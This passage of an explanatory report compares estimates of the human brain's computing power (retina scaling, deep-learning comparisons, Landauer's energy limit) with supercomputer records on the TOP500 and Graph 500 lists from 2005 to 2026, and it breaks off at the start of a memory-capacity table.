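The estimate depends on which cells in the retina are counted. Moravec's 1998 figures of 10^8 neurons in the retina and 10^11 in the brain give a ratio of 1,000, which puts the brain at 10^12 instructions per second. Reaching 10^13 requires leaving out the light-sensitive cells, which make up most of the retina's 10^8, and counting only the tens of millions of neurons behind them. The retina's weight is uncertain too. Moravec put it at 0.02 grams, whereas Sarpeshkar calculated 0.4 grams. Using Sarpeshkar's figure, the brain is only about 4,000 times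 as heavy as the retina, and the estimate is 4×10^12 instructions per second.

Moravec defended scaling by volume, arguing that evolution could have made the brain's neurons smaller and more numerous using the same total energy and materials. Sandberg objected that the retina and brain have different structures and constraints, and preferred to scale by neuron count. Neither rule is clearly right, because nobody knows which physical quantity scales with computation. Moravec (2000), *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, calls the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation" to be used until something better is available.

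### What else the retina does

Moravec left out several things the retina does besides detecting edges and motion. It adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day. It also compensates for its own delay by anticipating where a moving object will be, responds when an expected flash fails to arrive, and suppresses its signals while the eye jumps from one point to another.

Some later researchers trained artificial networks to predict the spikes of ganglion cells directly, which should capture whatever the cells are doing. Carlsmith examined two of these models. A 2019 network trained on salamander retinas predicted responses to natural images with a correlation above 0.7. The maximum possible was about 0.8, because the cells' own responses varied between showings of the same image. A 2017 network trained on primate retinas captured about 80 percent of the variation that a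 model could explain.

Both networks use far more computation than Moravec's figure of 1,000 instructions per second per cell. The salamander network takes about 2×10^10 FLOPs to predict one cell's output for one second. Most of that computation happens in the first layer, which all the cells share, so the computation per cell falls as the network handles more cells. Carlsmith assumed 2,500 cells, which gives about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell and 10^13 for the whole retina. The experiments typically recorded 5 to 15 cells, and at that number the computation per cell is about 200 times higher. For the primate network, he estimated 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^14 for the retina.

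Carlsmith's results for the whole brain vary with both the retina model and the scaling rule:

| Scaling rule | Brain relative to retina | Moravec (10^9 for the retina) | Salamander network (10^13) | Primate network (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4×10^3 to 10^5 | 4×10^12 to 10^14 | 4×10^16 to 10^18 | 4×10^17 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
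| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4×10^3 | 4×10^12 | 4×10^16 | 4×10^17 |

The higher columns may exaggerate what the retina needs. Nobody had tried to find the smallest network that would work, and predicting every spike is a stricter goal than detecting edges and motion. Carlsmith also found it surprising that including the retina's other functions would multiply Moravec's figure by 10,000 or more. An efficient image classifier needs only about 10^10 FLOP/s to name the object in a colour picture larger than those the salamander network handles. On the other hand, the retina networks still miss some of the cells' behaviour and were trained on only a few kinds of small black-and-white images. Carlsmith treats them as weak evidence that the brain needs more than his own range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

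Scaling up also assumes that a piece of cortex does about as much computing as a similar piece of retina. The retina changes less with experience, has fewer connections, and sends signals mostly in one direction, while the cortex has many loops. This suggests that the cortex needs more computation per neuron. Moravec thought the retina might instead do more computing than a similar piece of cortex, because vision matters so much to survival that evolution may have packed the retina unusually densely with useful circuits. Several retina specialists whom Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to the scaling. One of them, Markus Meister, did not consider the retina especially simple, and it probably has a hundred types of cell.

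### From hearing and movement to the whole brain

Kurzweil applied the same method to other regions. The neuroscientist Lloyd Watts had written software that reproduces how the auditory system locates the source of a sound, and it ran at about 10^11 calculations per second. Kurzweil estimated that the matching regions make up 0.1 percent of the brain, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain. He got 10^15 by scaling up from a simulation of part of the cerebellum.

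Estimates of the brain's computing power can depend heavily on whether they are scaled by neuron count or by mass. The cerebellum holds about 80 percent of the brain's neurons but only about 10 percent of its mass, so scaling from the cerebellum to the whole brain means multiplying by 1.25 for neuron count or by ten for mass. Most of the cerebellum's neurons also have comparatively few synapses, so an estimate of computation per neuron based on the cerebellum may be too low for the cortex.

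In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil nevertheless kept to his famous figure of 10^16 calculations per second. That is 10 to 100 times his regional results from the functional method, so it leaves some room for error.

### Drexler's comparison with deep learning

By the late 2010s, artificial neural networks could do several tasks that look more like the cortex's work than edge detection does. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, used these networks to compare computers with the brain in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He compared the share of a one-petaflop/s machine that a network needs to do a task at human speed with the share of the brain's current activity that a neural system would need for the same task. If the brain's share is larger, the machine has more capacity than the brain.

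- **Recognising images.** Google's Inception network, classifying ten pictures a second, uses about 10^10 FLOP/s, or a hundred-thousandth of the machine. The visual cortex makes up more than a tenth of the brain. If the job takes 1 percent of that region, it takes a thousandth of the brain, and the machine has 100 times the brain's capacity.
- **Transcribing speech.** Baidu's Deep Speech 2 uses about 10^9 FLOP/s, a millionth of the machine. Drexler again assumed a thousandth of the brain, so the machine comes out 1,000 times ahead.
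- **Translating.** Google's translation system uses about 10^11 FLOP/s at one sentence a second, a ten-thousandth of the machine. With 1 percent of the brain's activity on the other side, the machine is 100 times ahead.

These ratios imply that the brain's capacity is between 10^12 and 10^13 FLOP/s. Moravec's estimate based on the retina, which Drexler used as a cross-check, is 10^14. Drexler concluded that a petaflop/s machine (10^15 FLOP/s) probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw capacity.

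Drexler says the brain fractions are guesses, but the conclusion can hold even if they are far off. The petaflop/s machine would fall short on images only if the job took less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's activity, or about 0.01 percent of the visual cortex. Drexler thought it hard to argue that the job takes less than a thousandth of the brain, because so much of the visual cortex extracts features in a similar way.

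Carlsmith doubts that such a fraction means much. He compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The visual cortex does not set aside a block of neurons for naming objects. In mice, the neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to pictures are also affected by the animal's own movements. People also recognise far more than the 1,000 categories in the standard test, and image classifiers of that period did much worse on photographs unlike their training data.

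He redid the calculation with wider margins, allowing for image classification to use between 1 percent of the primary visual cortex and 10 percent of the whole visual cortex, and for fully human performance to take 10 to 1,000 times as much computation as an efficient classifier. The results for the whole brain ranged from 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. He admits that the factor of 1,000 was close to invented. Drexler has a partial answer to this adjustment, because his brain fraction is meant to cover only the network's narrow task, performed with the same faults. But this makes the fraction even harder to check, since no living brain does exactly that task.

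Drexler's comparison also leaves out the formation of long-term memories. He treated learning separately and calculated that a petaflop/s machine could train the image and speech networks in hours and the translation network in weeks. People take months or years to learn such skills, but they need far fewer examples than the networks did, so comparing learning times measures speed, not efficiency.

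Large language models make the method less dependent on narrow tasks. Four years after his report, Drexler wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that these models strengthen his conclusion because they extend the comparison to more obviously cognitive work. A single model can translate, summarise, hold a conversation, answer medical questions and write code, and it is much harder to argue that this range of work corresponds to only a tiny fraction of a brain.

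But the newer models also use more computation, and the estimate depends on both that computation and the share of the brain's activity that the model's work corresponds to. Suppose a language model uses 10^12 adjustable values to produce each word or piece of a word, at about two FLOPs per value, and produces ten of these a second. It then runs at 2×10^13 FLOP/s. If its work corresponds to 10 percent of the brain's activity, the whole brain comes to 2×10^14 FLOP/s, and Drexler's conclusion holds. If it corresponds to 1 percent, the brain comes to 2×10^15 FLOP/s, twice the capacity of Drexler's machine. Language models give direct evidence of how much computation is enough for the tasks they perform, and that evidence requires no guess about the brain.

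### The energy ceiling

Physics sets a limit that can be calculated without finding software to match a brain region. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Erasing a bit means setting a memory element to a fixed state, say 0, whether it held 0 or 1 before. Two possible states become one, which lowers the memory's entropy (roughly, the number of arrangements it could be in). Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the device must release heat into its surroundings to compensate.

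The minimum energy per bit is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2. The brain sheds its heat through the blood and skull, so the relevant temperature is that of the body, about 310 kelvin:

1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 2.97×10^-21 joules per bit

A 20-watt brain uses 20 joules a second. Dividing that by 2.97×10^-21 joules per bit gives about 6.7×10^21 bits erased per second, which Carlsmith rounds to 7×10^21.

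Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, calculated a higher ceiling of 1.6×10^22 from the same 20 watts because he put the minimum energy at 1.3×10^-21 joules per bit. That minimum is too small by a factor of about 2.3, so the lower ceiling is correct. The formula gives his figure if one uses the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm, so the error is probably a slip.

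The limit on bit erasures also implies a limit on FLOP/s, because an ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and puts out one, erasing at least as many bits as one number contains. For 8-bit numbers, an ideal computer running on the brain's power could therefore do at most about 8×10^20 FLOP/s. Known designs for digital multiplication erase many more bits along the way, about 512 for two 8-bit numbers, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

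### Why the ceiling is not an estimate

Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and real brains operate far above that minimum. In a blog post of the same title, Sandberg repeats a calculation he heard from Karlheinz Meier, a physicist who built brain-like hardware. By this calculation, one synaptic transmission uses about 10^-14 joules, enough to erase more than three million bits at the Landauer minimum, while the simplest models treat the transmission as a single addition. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel points out that a large share of the brain's energy also goes to upkeep, such as making proteins and fats. Riedel expects the brain's actual computation to be far below the ceiling implied by Landauer's principle.

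The argument has another gap. The brain doesn't perform FLOPs, so a limit on the bits it erases does not strictly limit the FLOP/s needed to match it. Carlsmith explains this by returning to his bridge analogy. If every brick needs a pound of mortar and the old bridge used 100,000 pounds, a builder who knows that the bridge is brick can infer that 100,000 bricks are enough. If the bridge is steel, the builder can't infer a definite number of bricks from the mortar. Using erased bits to limit FLOP/s requires assuming that a useful operation in the brain typically erases at least one bit, and that one FLOP is typically enough to imitate it. Riedel and another physicist, Jared Kaplan, found both assumptions plausible.

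Reversible computing is the main reason to doubt that a useful operation must erase a bit. An operation is reversible if its output is enough to reconstruct its input. Adding 58 and 23 to get 81 is irreversible, because many other pairs also add up to 81. If the computer keeps the 58 as well as the 81, it can recover the 23 and has erased nothing. A program can carry out a long calculation this way, copy the answer, and then run backwards to clear its intermediate results without erasing them. In principle any computation can be done like this with modestly more time and memory. A brain that did so could perform far more operations than the number of bits it erased.

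Nobody has shown that the brain uses reversible operations to save energy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, said that some slow processes in the brain might use less than the Landauer energy per operation. He knew of no evidence that such processes matter to thought, and none that rules them out, but thought it reasonable to assume that their effect is small. Riedel similarly argued that a system that already uses thousands of times the minimum energy for each operation would gain little by avoiding erasures. Paul Christiano was less sure, because evolution might have relied on reversible operations from the start if they were available.

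The ceiling is most useful for checking very high estimates of what neurons compute. Scaling up the network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one neuron gives 2×10^21 FLOP/s for the brain. If neurons performed that many 8-bit operations and erased 8 bits with each, they would erase 1.6×10^22 bits a second, more than twice what 20 watts allows. So either the brain does something that takes less energy, or it computes in a way that erases far fewer bits.

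The same argument doesn't limit how much computation a whole brain emulation would need. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10^25 FLOP/s for a model that includes the brain's metabolism is more than a thousand times the ceiling. The two figures are compatible because simulating a system, as in the hurricane forecast, can take far more computation than the system itself performs.

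## How fast were supercomputers in 2010, and which estimates had they passed?

Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many factors of ten, but the speed of the fastest computers in 2010 is documented. Every June and November, the TOP500 project ranks the world's supercomputers by their speed on the LINPACK benchmark. TOP500's *June 2010* (2010) lists Jaguar, a Cray machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, as the fastest. TOP500's *November 2010* (2010) lists Tianhe-1A first, a machine that China's National University of Defense Technology designed for a centre in Tianjin.

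| Machine | LINPACK speed (petaflop/s) | Peak speed (petaflop/s) | LINPACK as share of peak | Processor cores | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-1A | 2.57 | 4.70 | 55% | 186,368 | 4.04 |
| Jaguar | 1.76 | 2.33 | 75% | 224,162 | 6.95 |
| Nebulae | 1.27 | 2.98 | 43% | 120,640 | 2.58 |
| Roadrunner | 1.04 | 1.38 | 76% | 122,400 | 2.35 |

Jaguar's peak speed was 2.33 petaflop/s, calculated by multiplying its 224,162 cores by 2.6 billion cycles a second and four FLOPs per cycle. No real program keeps every core busy on every cycle, and Jaguar sustained 1.76 petaflop/s on LINPACK.

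According to TOP500's *No. 1 system in November 2010*, Tianhe-1A combined 14,336 Intel processors with 7,168 Nvidia graphics processors. Graphics processors do the same operation on many numbers at once, and they gave Tianhe-1A twice Jaguar's peak speed while using a little over half the power. They are harder to keep supplied with work, so Tianhe-1A sustained a smaller share of its peak than Jaguar did. Nebulae, another Chinese machine with graphics processors, had the highest peak of any computer on the June list but ranked second to Jaguar.

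Seven machines on the November list ran LINPACK at more than 1 petaflop/s. The ten fastest had a combined speed of 12.4 petaflop/s, well short of the 20 petaflop/s that Kurzweil estimated for the brain in 1999.

### What LINPACK measures

LINPACK times a computer while it solves a dense system of linear equations, in which almost every unknown appears in every equation. The computer subtracts multiples of one equation from the others to eliminate the unknowns one at a time. For n equations, this takes about (2/3)n^3 FLOPs on n^2 coefficients. A system of a million equations has 10^12 coefficients and needs about 6.7×10^17 FLOPs, which would take Tianhe-1A a little over four minutes at its LINPACK speed.

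This task suits a supercomputer unusually well. It involves hundreds of thousands of operations for every coefficient, so a processor can work for a long time on each block of numbers it fetches from memory before it needs the next one. Operators may also choose the problem size and tune the software to their machine, according to TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark*. They tend to choose very large problems, because the arithmetic per coefficient grows with n. TOP500 warns that the result does not reflect a system's overall performance, "as no single number ever can".

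Jack Dongarra, who introduced the LINPACK benchmark, later worked with Heroux to propose an alternative that depends more on moving data. Their paper, *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems* (Heroux and Dongarra, 2013), called LINPACK "increasingly unreliable" as a guide to many scientific and engineering programs. It is a poor guide to brain simulations because a simple model does about one addition for each synaptic weight it fetches. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a spiking network of human size on a much newer machine, and the program sustained about 1 percent of its processors' peak speed. The LINPACK scores of 2010 are therefore best read as close to the most those machines could do in 64-bit arithmetic.

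### Numerical precision

The 64-bit requirement, by contrast, understates how fast the machines could run for this purpose. A 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, which engineers want because small rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. Noisy synapses need far less precision, perhaps only the 8 bits Carlsmith guessed.

Lower precision offered little gain in 2010, because the processors had no fast floating-point arithmetic below 32 bits. Tianhe-1A's chips could process 32-bit numbers twice as fast as 64-bit ones, giving the machine a 32-bit peak of about 9.4 petaflop/s. That is slightly below Kurzweil's lower figure of 10^16, and real programs would have run below that peak.

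Lower precision made more difference to the cheapest hardware. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, estimated in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from the turn of 2010, that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could reach around 10^13 FLOP/s when multiplying matrices of 32-bit numbers. By that measure, a desktop computer had already reached the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain.

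Chip makers have since added circuits for 16-bit and smaller numbers, largely because AI software can use them, and the gap between low-precision and 64-bit speed has widened. A newer benchmark, HPL-MxP, lets a computer do most of the work of solving the equations at low precision and then correct the answer. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, scores 16.7 exaflop/s on this benchmark, 9.2 times its LINPACK speed. Comparing such a score with a LINPACK figure from 2010 would overstate the growth in speed, because part of the difference comes from the lower precision.

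### When the record passed each estimate

The LINPACK record passed Moravec's retina-based estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s (100 teraflop/s) in 2005. IBM's BlueGene/L ran at 70.7 teraflop/s in November 2004 (TOP500, *November 2004*) and reached 136.8 teraflop/s by June 2005, after IBM doubled its size (TOP500, *June 2005*). Roadrunner first sustained a petaflop/s on 26 May 2008, according to OSTI's *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier*. TOP500's June 2008 list put it at more than twice the speed of BlueGene/L, which had by then reached 478 teraflop/s.

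Japan's K computer passed 10^16 flop/s about a year later than Kurzweil had forecast for Japanese machines. It was only partly built in June 2011, and TOP500's *November 2011* (2011) lists it at 10.51 petaflop/s.

Supercomputers took longer to pass Kurzweil's 1999 figure. TOP500's *June 2013* (2013) lists China's Tianhe-2 first at 33.9 petaflop/s, replacing Titan, which had led with 17.6. Sequoia, which Kurzweil cited in defence of his prediction, is on the same list at 17.2 petaflop/s, though its peak speed was 20.

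The gap between peak and sustained speed also appears at 10^17 flop/s. China's Sunway TaihuLight had a peak of 125 petaflop/s but never exceeded 93 on LINPACK, so Summit, at Oak Ridge, was the first to pass 100 on that benchmark, in TOP500's *June 2018* (2018). Frontier, also at Oak Ridge, passed 10^18 in TOP500's *June 2022* (2022). The commentary on that list gives the previous leader, Japan's Fugaku, a peak above 1 exaflop/s, but the table lists 537 petaflop/s. The higher figure is correct only for 32-bit arithmetic.

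| Threshold (FLOP/s) | Brain estimate it stands for | First list with a LINPACK score above it | Machine and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Moravec (1998), scaled up from the retina | June 2005 | BlueGene/L, 1.37×10^14 |
| 10^15 | Zollar (2007); Tegmark (2017); the level Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not enough | June 2008 | Roadrunner, 1.03×10^15 |
| 2.2×10^15 | *Scientific American*'s graphic (2011), as reported | November 2010 | Tianhe-1A, 2.57×10^15 |
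| 10^16 | Merkle (1989); Kurzweil (2005) | November 2011 | K computer, 1.05×10^16 |
| 2×10^16 | Kurzweil (1999) | June 2013 | Tianhe-2, 3.39×10^16 |
| 4×10^16 | Modha (2009) | June 2016 | Sunway TaihuLight, 9.30×10^16 |
| 10^17 | Bostrom (1998); the top of Carlsmith's range | June 2018 | Summit, 1.22×10^17 |
| 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), for a spiking network | June 2022 | Frontier, 1.10×10^18 |
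| 10^19 | Kurzweil (2005), upper bound for simulating a particular person | Not passed by November 2026 | |
| 2×10^21 | Beniaguev and colleagues' network, scaled up to the brain | Not passed by November 2026 | |

By 2008, supercomputers had passed every estimate of the brain's processing power of 10^15 operations per second or less. They passed the magazine's estimate of 2.2 petaflop/s only in November 2010, since Jaguar had reached just 1.76 petaflop/s. At the end of 2010, they had not passed any estimate of 10^16 or more, including both of Kurzweil's.

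Measured by peak speed instead of LINPACK, supercomputers passed 2×10^16 flop/s about a year earlier, 4×10^16 three years earlier, and 10^17 two years earlier. The choice of measure makes hardly any difference for 2010. Jaguar's peak was already above 2.2 petaflop/s in June, but no machine on either list had a peak of even half of 10^16 flop/s.

The supercomputer speed record took three years to rise from 10^14 to 10^15, and the next three tenfold increases took about three and a half, six and a half, and four years. A tenfold error in the brain estimate therefore shifts the date when supercomputers passed the brain by about three to seven years. Carlsmith's full range, from 10^13 to 10^17, spans well over a decade of supercomputer progress.

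### The record in 2026

China's LineShine, in Shenzhen, leads the November 2026 list at 2.198 exaflop/s, about 860 times the speed of Tianhe-1A. The top ten has not changed since June (TOP500, 2026). In a 2010 post, Legg extrapolated the LINPACK record to about 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020, which was about two years too early. He also suggested 10^20 before 2030, which would now require the record to grow 45-fold in three years.

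El Capitan's mixed-precision score of 1.67×10^19 is above Kurzweil's upper bound of 10^19, though its LINPACK score is not. It is unclear whether the mixed-precision score counts as passing his estimate, because he specified no precision. Researchers have also cited such scores when repeating the old claim. An Oak Ridge press release, still available from innovations-report as *Super speeds for super AI*, quotes the computer scientist Feiyi Wang on Frontier's 9.95 exaflop/s at mixed precision. Wang said that researchers were approaching the point where they could simulate the human brain. But like LINPACK, the benchmark used for that score measures how fast a machine solves a dense system of equations, so it is weak evidence about how fast a simulated brain would run.

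The TOP500 is a poor guide to AI companies' computers, because most of these companies don't submit LINPACK scores. The top ten in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) includes one cloud system with Nvidia's H100 chips, Microsoft's Eagle, at 561 petaflop/s. AI data centres can be much larger than Eagle. Elon Musk's company xAI opened Colossus in Memphis in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, and companies have built bigger sites since.

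In 64-bit arithmetic, 100,000 H100s have a combined peak of roughly 6.7 exaflop/s, about two and a half times LineShine's peak of 2.7. At 16-bit precision, each H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly fifteen times its 64-bit peak, so the total is 10^20. That is 45 times LineShine's LINPACK score, but the score is a measured speed in 64-bit arithmetic, so the two aren't directly comparable. The 16-bit total is a twentieth of the 2×10^21 in the last row of the table.

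### Power

Tianhe-1A drew about 200,000 times as much power as a 20-watt brain, and Jaguar about 350,000 times as much. The Oak Ridge release puts the brain's power use at only about a dozen watts, which would raise both ratios by two-thirds. Dividing speed by power gives operations per joule, a measure of efficiency that does not depend on machine size. For Tianhe-1A this is 2.57×10^15 ÷ 4.04×10^6, or about 640 million FLOPs per joule.

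Calculating the brain's operations per joule in the same way requires an estimate of how many operations it performs per second. If it does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it performs 5×10^13 FLOP per joule, and at 10^18 FLOP/s it performs 5×10^16.

| Machine | Power (megawatts) | FLOPs per joule | Brain's advantage at 10^15 FLOP/s | Brain's advantage at 10^18 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
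| Jaguar | 6.95 | 2.5×10^8 | 200,000 times | 200 million times |
| Tianhe-1A | 4.04 | 6.4×10^8 | 79,000 times | 79 million times |
| LineShine | 42.2 | 5.2×10^10 | 960 times | 960,000 times |

A high estimate of the brain's processing power makes the brain look both harder to match and more efficient, so the two comparisons are not independent evidence of its superiority. The 10^18 column uses Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for the computation needed to simulate a brain as a spiking network, so it compares the electricity such a simulation would use with the energy a brain uses.

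At Tianhe-1A's efficiency, a 2010 supercomputer would have needed about 1.6 gigawatts to reach 10^18 FLOP/s, a prohibitive amount and more than most nuclear reactors produce. At LineShine's efficiency, the same speed would take about 19 megawatts, or 19 kilowatts if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. These figures assume that the brain software would run as efficiently as LINPACK.

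## Does the answer change if memory and data movement are counted?

A simulated brain would run less efficiently than LINPACK because it does very little arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory. In the simplest model, a synaptic event requires a single addition, which takes less than a billionth of a second, but the processor must first fetch the synaptic weight and the receiving neuron's voltage. A neuron's thousands of targets are scattered among billions of other cells, and the processor can't identify the data it needs until the neuron fires.

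Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. This suits LINPACK, which reuses its numbers, but the synapse data needed for a brain simulation is rarely in the cache. A processor of 2010 needed roughly 100 nanoseconds to fetch a number from main memory, and in that time one of Jaguar's cores could have done about 1,000 FLOPs. If the number is on another node (one of the thousands of separate computers that make up a supercomputer), the request must cross a network and takes tens of times longer. Programmers can offset some of the delay by keeping many requests under way at once, but the memory and the network can handle only a limited number.

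Carlsmith acknowledges that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in brain modelling, so his estimates alone cannot show whether a particular machine could do the brain's work.

### Traversed edges per second

Specialists in data-heavy computing had a similar complaint about LINPACK. In insideHPC's *Really Fast or Really Productive Pick One* (2012), John Gustafson of Intel Labs said that vendors had made 64-bit arithmetic so fast that it was almost irrelevant for predicting performance across the full range of applications. An international team led by Sandia National Laboratories had already introduced an alternative in 2010, the Graph 500 benchmark, which ranks computers by how fast they follow links in a large network.

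Such a network is called a graph, its points are vertices and its links are edges. In a graph of Facebook, for example, each person is a vertex and each friendship is an edge. The benchmark program generates a random graph, picks 64 starting vertices and runs a breadth-first search from each. Each search visits all the neighbours of the starting vertex, then all their unvisited neighbours, and so on until it has reached every vertex it can. To follow an edge, the computer has to check whether it has already visited the vertex at the other end, and that record could be stored anywhere in the machine. The score is the number of edges divided by the search time, in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The search involves almost no floating-point arithmetic.

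A brain can't run the benchmark, but it is a network too. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) treats neurons as vertices and synapses as edges, and counts each synaptic event as one traversed edge:

1.8×10^14 to 3.2×10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS

These are the same events that Merkle, Bostrom and Tegmark counted, so the estimate adds no new information about the brain. Only the measure of computer performance differs. At one FLOP per synaptic event, the range is 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 FLOP/s, and Tianhe-1A ran LINPACK at 4 to 140 times that speed. Measured in TEPS, however, the machines of 2010 were far behind the brain.

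AI Impacts describes its figure as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate a brain's connections and spikes, because the figure leaves out signals inside neurons. AI Impacts also assumes that traversing an edge is about as demanding as delivering a spike. A spike's timing may carry extra information, but one author expected this to change the result by less than a factor of two.

A vertex in the benchmark also has far fewer links than a neuron, an average of 32 compared with 3,600 to 6,400. AI Impacts expects this to matter little, because the search time depends mainly on the total number of links. The brain's network might even be easier to handle than the benchmark's, which has random links, because many of the brain's links may be local and a computer could keep neighbouring neurons on the same node.

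### The first Graph 500 list

The November 2010 Graph 500 list ranks Intrepid, an IBM machine at Argonne National Laboratory, first with 7.09 billion TEPS. Sandia National Laboratories' *Tougher rating system evaluates nine supercomputer capabilities* (2010) gives 6.6 billion for the same run. Sandia probably counted in units of 2^30 instead of 10^9, which would explain the difference. The brain estimate is 2,500 to 90,000 times the 7.09 billion figure.

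That factor exaggerates the weakness of the hardware. The benchmark's specification, Bader, Berry and colleagues' *Graph 500 Benchmarks 1 (“Search”) and 2 (“Shortest Path”)* (2010), reached version 1.0 on 1 October 2010, less than seven weeks before the results came out. Most entrants also used only part of their machines. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *ALCF's Intrepid Ranked #1 Graph 500 List* shows that Intrepid used 8,192 of its 40,960 nodes. Jaguar used only 512 of its about 18,700 nodes, ran the organisers' unoptimised code, and scored 0.86 billion.

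Tianhe-1A, the LINPACK leader, is not on the list. Richard Murphy, the Sandia computer scientist who led work on the benchmark, said some operators of machines with high LINPACK rankings had run the test but withheld the results because their machines "would shine much less brightly".

Later results show how much the early programs wasted. Graph 500 lists Hopper, a Cray machine in California, at 25.0 billion TEPS in June 2011. Five months later it reached 112.7 billion on the same 1,800 nodes with a graph of the same size, according to the November 2011 list from Graph 500. Better software must account for most of that gain. AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* mentions that a third-generation iPad scored 0.03 billion TEPS, as much as 35 of Intrepid's nodes in 2010. (The iPad had an easier job, since its graph fitted in a single memory.)

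The 2011 scores therefore give a fairer idea of what 2010 hardware could do. TOP500's *Highlights* (2010) ranks Tsubame 2.0 in Tokyo fourth in the world on LINPACK. It reached 99.9 billion TEPS, which cuts the shortfall to a factor of between 180 and 6,400. Hopper, also among the ten fastest machines of late 2010, scored 112.7 billion TEPS with less than a third of its cores. If its score had grown in proportion to the number of cores, the whole machine would have reached about 400 billion, still 45 to 1,600 times too slow. That assumption is optimistic, because communication gets harder as a machine grows.

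| List | Machine | TEPS | Shortfall, lowest brain estimate | Shortfall, highest brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | Intrepid, one fifth of the machine | 7.1×10^9 | 2,500 times | 90,000 times |
| November 2011 | Tsubame 2.0 | 1.0×10^11 | 180 times | 6,400 times |
| November 2014 | Sequoia | 2.4×10^13 | none | 27 times |
| June 2025 | Fugaku | 2.0×10^14 | none | 3.1 times |
| November 2025 | Cluster of 8,192 H100 processors | 4.1×10^14 | none | 1.6 times |

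Sequoia had passed the bottom of the brain's range by November 2014, more than nine years after the LINPACK record passed 10^14 FLOP/s. The 2025 record, from a commercial data centre in Dallas, was still below the top of the range, although NVIDIA reports that the system was more than twice as fast as comparable systems on the list.

The later scores probably overstate how well the machines could simulate a brain. Since about 2012, the leading programs have used a shortcut. Once the search has reached much of the graph, the program checks each unvisited vertex for a neighbour that the search has already reached, and stops checking when it finds one. It skips the vertex's remaining edges, but the score still counts them. A brain simulation can't use this shortcut, because every spike that arrives at a synapse affects the receiving neuron.

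The test graphs are also smaller than a brain. Intrepid's graph had 69 billion vertices, not far from the brain's 86 billion neurons, but only 1.1 trillion edges, less than 1 percent of the brain's synapses. The benchmark's two biggest size classes, "large" and "huge", take up 140 and 1,100 terabytes according to Graph 500, and no machine could handle either in 2010. Even a "huge" graph has about 70 trillion edges, less than half of AI Impacts' lowest estimate of the brain's synapses. The graph used for the 2025 record had 35 trillion edges.

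### Converting TEPS back to FLOP/s

AI Impacts also converted its TEPS estimate for the brain into FLOP/s, which gives a much higher figure than counting one FLOP per event. In AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS*, the top eight machines on the Graph 500 achieve 1 to 2 billion TEPS for every teraflop/s (10^12 FLOP/s) of LINPACK speed, with a median of 1.9 billion. Dividing the brain's TEPS by that median gives about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

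This treats the brain as if it had the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as a supercomputer of 2014. That ratio works out to about 530 FLOPs per synaptic event, more than five times Carlsmith's upper figure for a synapse. The number reflects how much arithmetic capacity engineers chose to build for each unit of communication, and nothing about neurons supports it.

The ratio is not stable among computers either:

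- Jugene, a German machine, reached 18.4 billion TEPS in June 2011 on 131,072 of its 294,912 cores. The engineering site FEA.ru reproduces a TOP500 table that gives the full machine 825.5 teraflop/s. Scaled to the cores used, this is only 0.05 billion TEPS per teraflop/s.
- Fugaku achieved 0.23 billion TEPS per teraflop/s in 2022, based on scores reported by ACN Newswire (2022). Its Graph 500 score had doubled by June 2025, on slightly fewer nodes, which raised the ratio to about 0.48 billion.
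- The H100 cluster managed about 0.75 billion TEPS per teraflop/s of peak speed. Its ratio to LINPACK speed would be somewhat higher.

With Jugene's ratio, the estimate for the same brain would be 3.6×10^17 to 1.3×10^19 FLOP/s, about 40 times as high. An estimate of the brain's power should not rise just because a computer has poor graph software. The converted range is better read as the LINPACK speed that a machine built like those of 2014 would need to match the brain's TEPS. Carlsmith discusses estimates based on communication only briefly and says he has not vetted them.

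### Memory capacity

A simulation also has to store its synapses. Jaguar had about 16 gigabytes of memory per node, or roughly 300 terabytes in all. Tianhe-1A had about 230 terabytes of main memory and about 20 more on its graphics processors.

| Bytes per synapse | Memory for 10^14 synapses | Memory for 10^15 synapses |
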